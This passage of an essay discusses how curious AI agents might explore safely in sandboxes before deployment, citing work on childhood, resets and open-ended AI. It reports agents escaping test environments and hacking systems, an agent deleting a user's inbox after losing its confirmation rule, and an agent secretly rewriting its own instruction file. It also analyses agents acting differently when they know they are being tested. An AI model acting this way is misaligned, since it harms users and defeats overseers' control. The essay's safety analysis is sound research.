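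Self-handicapping should carry over better, because a weak push does less damage than a strong one even if the stranger being pushed has no idea what the robot is doing. It would also be fairly easy to test. Researchers could run the conflicts built by Xie and colleagues with two groups of curious agents, one with full privileges and one that can read everything but change only its own files, then count how many other tasks survive and measure how much each group learns.

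## Is it enough to let agents explore only in a protected place?

An engineer could avoid many of these problems by keeping a curious agent away from people until it has done most of its exploring. The agent would start in a sandbox, a closed environment where nothing it does affects anyone outside. Later it would go to work with its curiosity mostly switched off. Human lives follow roughly the same order, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks the benefits of exploring first help explain why childhood is so long.

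### Childhood as a protected period

A diner can return to a reliable restaurant or try a new one, which may be worse but will teach her something. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) uses this choice to illustrate the trade-off between exploring and exploiting what one already knows. Suppose a meal at the old restaurant is worth 5. The new one has a one-in-four chance of always serving meals worth 10, and otherwise its meals are worth nothing. If the diner has *n* dinners left, staying with the old restaurant is worth 5*n*. Trying the new one once and then going to whichever is better is worth 6.25*n* − 3.75 on average, so it is the better choice only if she has more than three dinners left.

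So it makes sense to explore early, when a learner knows little and has a long time to use what it finds. But a young animal also has to eat, and Gopnik's answer is that adults provide the food. Even in foraging societies, children can't support themselves until they are at least fifteen, whereas chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about seven.

She compares development to simulated annealing, a computer search that makes random changes to a solution. In the standard version, the search accepts a change that makes the solution worse by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is the "temperature". When Δ is 1, it accepts the change about 61 percent of the time at a temperature of 2, and less than 1 percent of the time at 0.2. A high starting temperature helps the search escape a solution that is only better than its near neighbours, and lowering the temperature lets it settle. Most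 of the changes it tries at high temperatures are bad, which is harmless in a computer search, but an agent that explored a kitchen this way could do a lot of damage.

Gopnik's own experiments suggest that children search more widely. In one, some machines lit up for single blocks and others only for combinations. Both children and adults first thought combinations less likely, but children were better at accepting the combination rule when the evidence favoured it. *Childhood unpredictability and the development of exploration* offers some support for the idea that protection matters. Children who reported a more unpredictable childhood chose the informative option less often in a game, in a study of 78 children and a replication with 84. This is a correlation, so something else in those children's lives may explain it.

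The evolutionary part of the argument is harder to test. Gopnik acknowledges that childhood may be long simply because a large brain takes a long time to grow. Chickens, by contrast, hatch with elaborate but narrow abilities and mature quickly, which suits a predictable environment. A robot that sorts identical parcels may not need a protected period of exploration either.

### Playgrounds for agents

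Cloos and colleagues similarly propose that artificial agents learn through play before they work. They think an agent should explore freely in suitable settings and strictly follow instructions everywhere else. They also warn that self-directed play could weaken oversight, so they call for extra monitoring and containment alongside the usual safety training. On their island, which was such a setting, the software recorded everything the agents did, and the agents had no access to the internet or to the simulator's code.

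But an artificial agent doesn't have to explore and work in that order. Honeybees divide the two jobs between scouts and workers. Gopnik thinks childhood has an advantage over this arrangement because the child who learns and the adult who benefits are the same person, so nobody can free-ride on another's discoveries. Free-riding isn't an obvious problem among copies of an agent. Engineers could keep some copies exploring in a sandbox indefinitely and put others to work outside it, giving them only the explorers' notes that a person has checked. The working copies would need much less curiosity, but they might also handle surprises less well.

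### Habits from a world that resets

One of the island agents tried to wear the ring but couldn't place it around itself. It put the ring at its starting point, walked off the edge of the island and reappeared at the starting point, inside the ring. Agents saved instructions for this trick in their notes, which they rarely deleted. The trick worked on the island, but it would be dangerous for a robot on a balcony.

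The habit of accepting losses may be harder to spot in an agent's notes. Suppose the ring is worth 1 unit for each hour it is available, and a hard throw teaches the agent something worth 1 unit but has a 10 percent chance of losing the ring. With hourly resets, a lost ring is gone for half an hour on average, so the expected loss is 0.05 units and the throw is worthwhile. If nobody replaces the ring for a year, the expected loss is 876 units. An agent that learned to "throw it and see" under hourly resets will therefore make a bad choice when a lost ring stays lost for a year.

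At least one agent knew about the resets. It had left twenty-five blocks scattered across a plain, said they would all be gone by the next session, and took a farewell walk among them. It might have removed the blocks in a world without resets, but Cloos and colleagues didn't test that.

The obvious remedy is to make losses last inside the sandbox too, but this makes learning harder. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) introduces a setting, ρ, that runs from 0 to 1 and controls how many states an agent can't undo and how severe they are, without changing the task's difficulty. Across eight simulated object-handling environments, the performance of methods designed to learn without resets collapsed as ρ rose, because the agents got permanently stuck. It would probably be better to start with frequent resets and then make them rarer, so that the agent learns basic skills before its mistakes have lasting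 consequences. The benchmark doesn't show whether an agent trained with resets becomes careful when they stop.

### Nobody there to object

Childhood protects children without isolating them from other people. A toddler who grabs someone's toy usually finds out at once that the owner minds. An agent alone in a protected place doesn't learn this, however long it stays, because nothing there belongs to anyone else.

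Engineers could add simulated bystanders. The software behind the island already supports several agents in one world and lets them chat. Some bystanders should object immediately, and others should be away when the damage happens and discover it later. If all of them complained immediately, an agent might learn to treat silence as permission.

Simulated bystanders will raise only the objections that their designers thought of or that the language model playing them happens to generate. The agent may also learn how these particular characters behave instead of learning to be considerate. Researchers could check for this by training it with bystanders who care about their furniture and then testing it with bystanders who care about their sleep.

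Some researchers hope that agents will become cooperative on their own if they spend enough time together. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not carry over when agents run for longer or with fewer restrictions, and that groups of agents can also make failures worse under those conditions. I think they are right to ask for evidence, because two agents can cooperate well with each other while harming a bystander.

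### When the boundary fails

A sandbox also has to keep the agent in. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems (Reuters, December 2026). The Reuters report doesn't link these incidents to curiosity.

Curiosity could still give an agent an extra reason to leave the protected place. If its novelty bonus is one divided by the number of visits, a room it has entered a hundred times earns it 0.01, while an unfamiliar way out earns 1. The longer the agent stays, the more attractive the exit becomes by comparison. Engineers could reduce this incentive by ending the session or adding new things to explore before the novelty inside runs out.

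The second half of the proposal, strict instruction-following outside the sandbox, can fail as well. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, that had instructions to ask for confirmation before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, the software condensed the conversation and dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting the inbox, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own SOUL.md file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. (Cloos and colleagues modelled their agents' SOUL.md on OpenClaw's.)

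Neither agent had to break out of anything. These cases suggest that a restraint shouldn't exist only as text that the agent can lose or edit. If the email program blocks deletions until the user confirms them, the restraint works even if the agent forgets the rule.

### Widening access gradually

Children move from protection to responsibility gradually. Gopnik notes that they start school, or begin to take part in adult work, at around five to seven, many years before they can support themselves. An agent could similarly start in a sandbox, move to a copy of a real office, then get read-only access to the real office, and later get permission to change a few files.

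Each stage provides only limited evidence about the next. After 300 runs without an accident, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that the chance of an accident is below about 1 percent per run. If the next stage has 10,000 runs, there could still be up to about 100 accidents. This estimate applies only if the new runs resemble the old ones and the agent stays the same.

Sheth and colleagues doubt the second assumption for agents that keep changing. They define the estimated risk of a future output A as

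R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

where h(A) is the harm it does and M_t is what an observer has learned by time t. An output counts as acceptably safe if R_t(A) is at most some threshold ε. A safety certificate fails when one output passes this test but a later one exceeds ε. The definition describes a possible failure and doesn't show how likely it is, since an output can be new and surprising without being harmful. It does imply that engineers should test a changing agent repeatedly. If the agent gets a new tool or a new underlying model, it would be sensible to move it back a stage. Human development also has a step back of this kind, as Gopnik describes adolescence as a time of renewed exploration and risk-taking.

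An agent in any of these stages needs to know which rules apply, so engineers could give each setting a clear marker that the agent can't forge. But a marker makes the sandbox less useful for testing. If the agent knows it is in a sandbox, its good behaviour there may be weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere, and its bad behaviour may be harmless play.

One way around this is to mislabel places in only one direction. Engineers can sometimes label a sandbox as real to test whether the agent holds back, because an agent that believes the label will at worst be too careful. They must never label a real place as a playground. The test will stop working if the agent meets so many false "real" labels that it no longer believes them, so engineers should use it sparingly.

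### Does restraint carry over?

The experiments described so far give clearer evidence that skills transfer than that restraint does. The island agents used their notes to build more towers, but they did so in the same simulated world. The RATs system carried skills from simulated play to real robots, but that result doesn't show whether the robots were gentler with objects outside the task.

The remote-controlled race car comes closer, because it stayed within its safety limits on a real track. But it was still checking every step against its harm budget, so the experiment shows that a safeguard can work outside a simulator. It doesn't show that an agent will stay careful out of habit once the safeguard is gone. That gives engineers a reason to keep the safeguard running when the agent leaves the sandbox.

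More realistic simulators would help with physical skills, since a robot that has practised with accurate friction will drop fewer cups. They help less with restraint if breaking a simulated cup still has no consequences for anyone. A useful experiment would train agents with and without lasting losses, and with and without simulated bystanders, then compare them in an unfamiliar place where damage is permanent. Researchers would need to count the damage that isn't part of the task score.

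### The dispute over open-ended systems

Even a good sandbox eventually runs out of things to discover. This matters most to researchers who want AI systems that never stop discovering. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds its output both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting the output at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The two conditions are:

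- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

In other words, there is always something further ahead that is harder to predict, and seeing more of the past always makes prediction easier. A television showing static fails the first condition once the observer has learned that the picture is random. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

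Hughes and colleagues argue that an AI able to outperform people at a wide range of tasks must be open-ended, because people gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended discovery. They doubt that a system could learn to be open-ended from a fixed set of data, since it has to keep responding to what it has already found. They also show how a closed world limits discovery. An agent called AdA trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, but after about a month its behaviour showed little that was new, because the tasks weren't varied enough and its neural network was too small.

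Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) raised the safety worry before either paper, asking in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* whether anyone could predictably control a system built to be creative. Sheth and colleagues go further and describe a three-way trade-off between safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two must worsen the third. Their example is OpenClaw, whose users shared more than 5,400 add-on skills within sixty days of its launch, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the collection. This example shows that safety fell behind, but not that this was unavoidable.

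The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Hughes and colleagues say that researchers should pursue safety and open-endedness "in tandem" and that an unsafe open-ended system isn't worth building. Sheth and colleagues say at one point that researchers must address the risks before further development, but later say they don't want to constrain development broadly. Their firmest demand concerns deployment where failures could be severe or irreversible.

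Hughes and colleagues also suggest that safety and usefulness partly coincide, because a system that people can no longer understand is no longer learnable, and so no longer open-ended for them. I find this only partly reassuring, because a robot that kept finding new ways to break furniture would still be open-ended if people who had watched the earlier ways found each new one a little easier to predict.

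A more practical disagreement is over where agents should explore. Hughes and colleagues suggest using the internet itself as an environment, because it is rich, keeps growing and contains much that matters to people. For the same reasons, an agent exploring there could affect many bystanders. Sheth and colleagues favour sandboxes, realistic simulations and limits on real-world actions while methods of oversight improve. A read-only copy of part of the web would be a reasonable compromise for now. It would give an agent far more to discover than an island with twelve cubes and would keep it from changing anyone's pages, but the agent couldn't learn how the pages' owners would react to changes.
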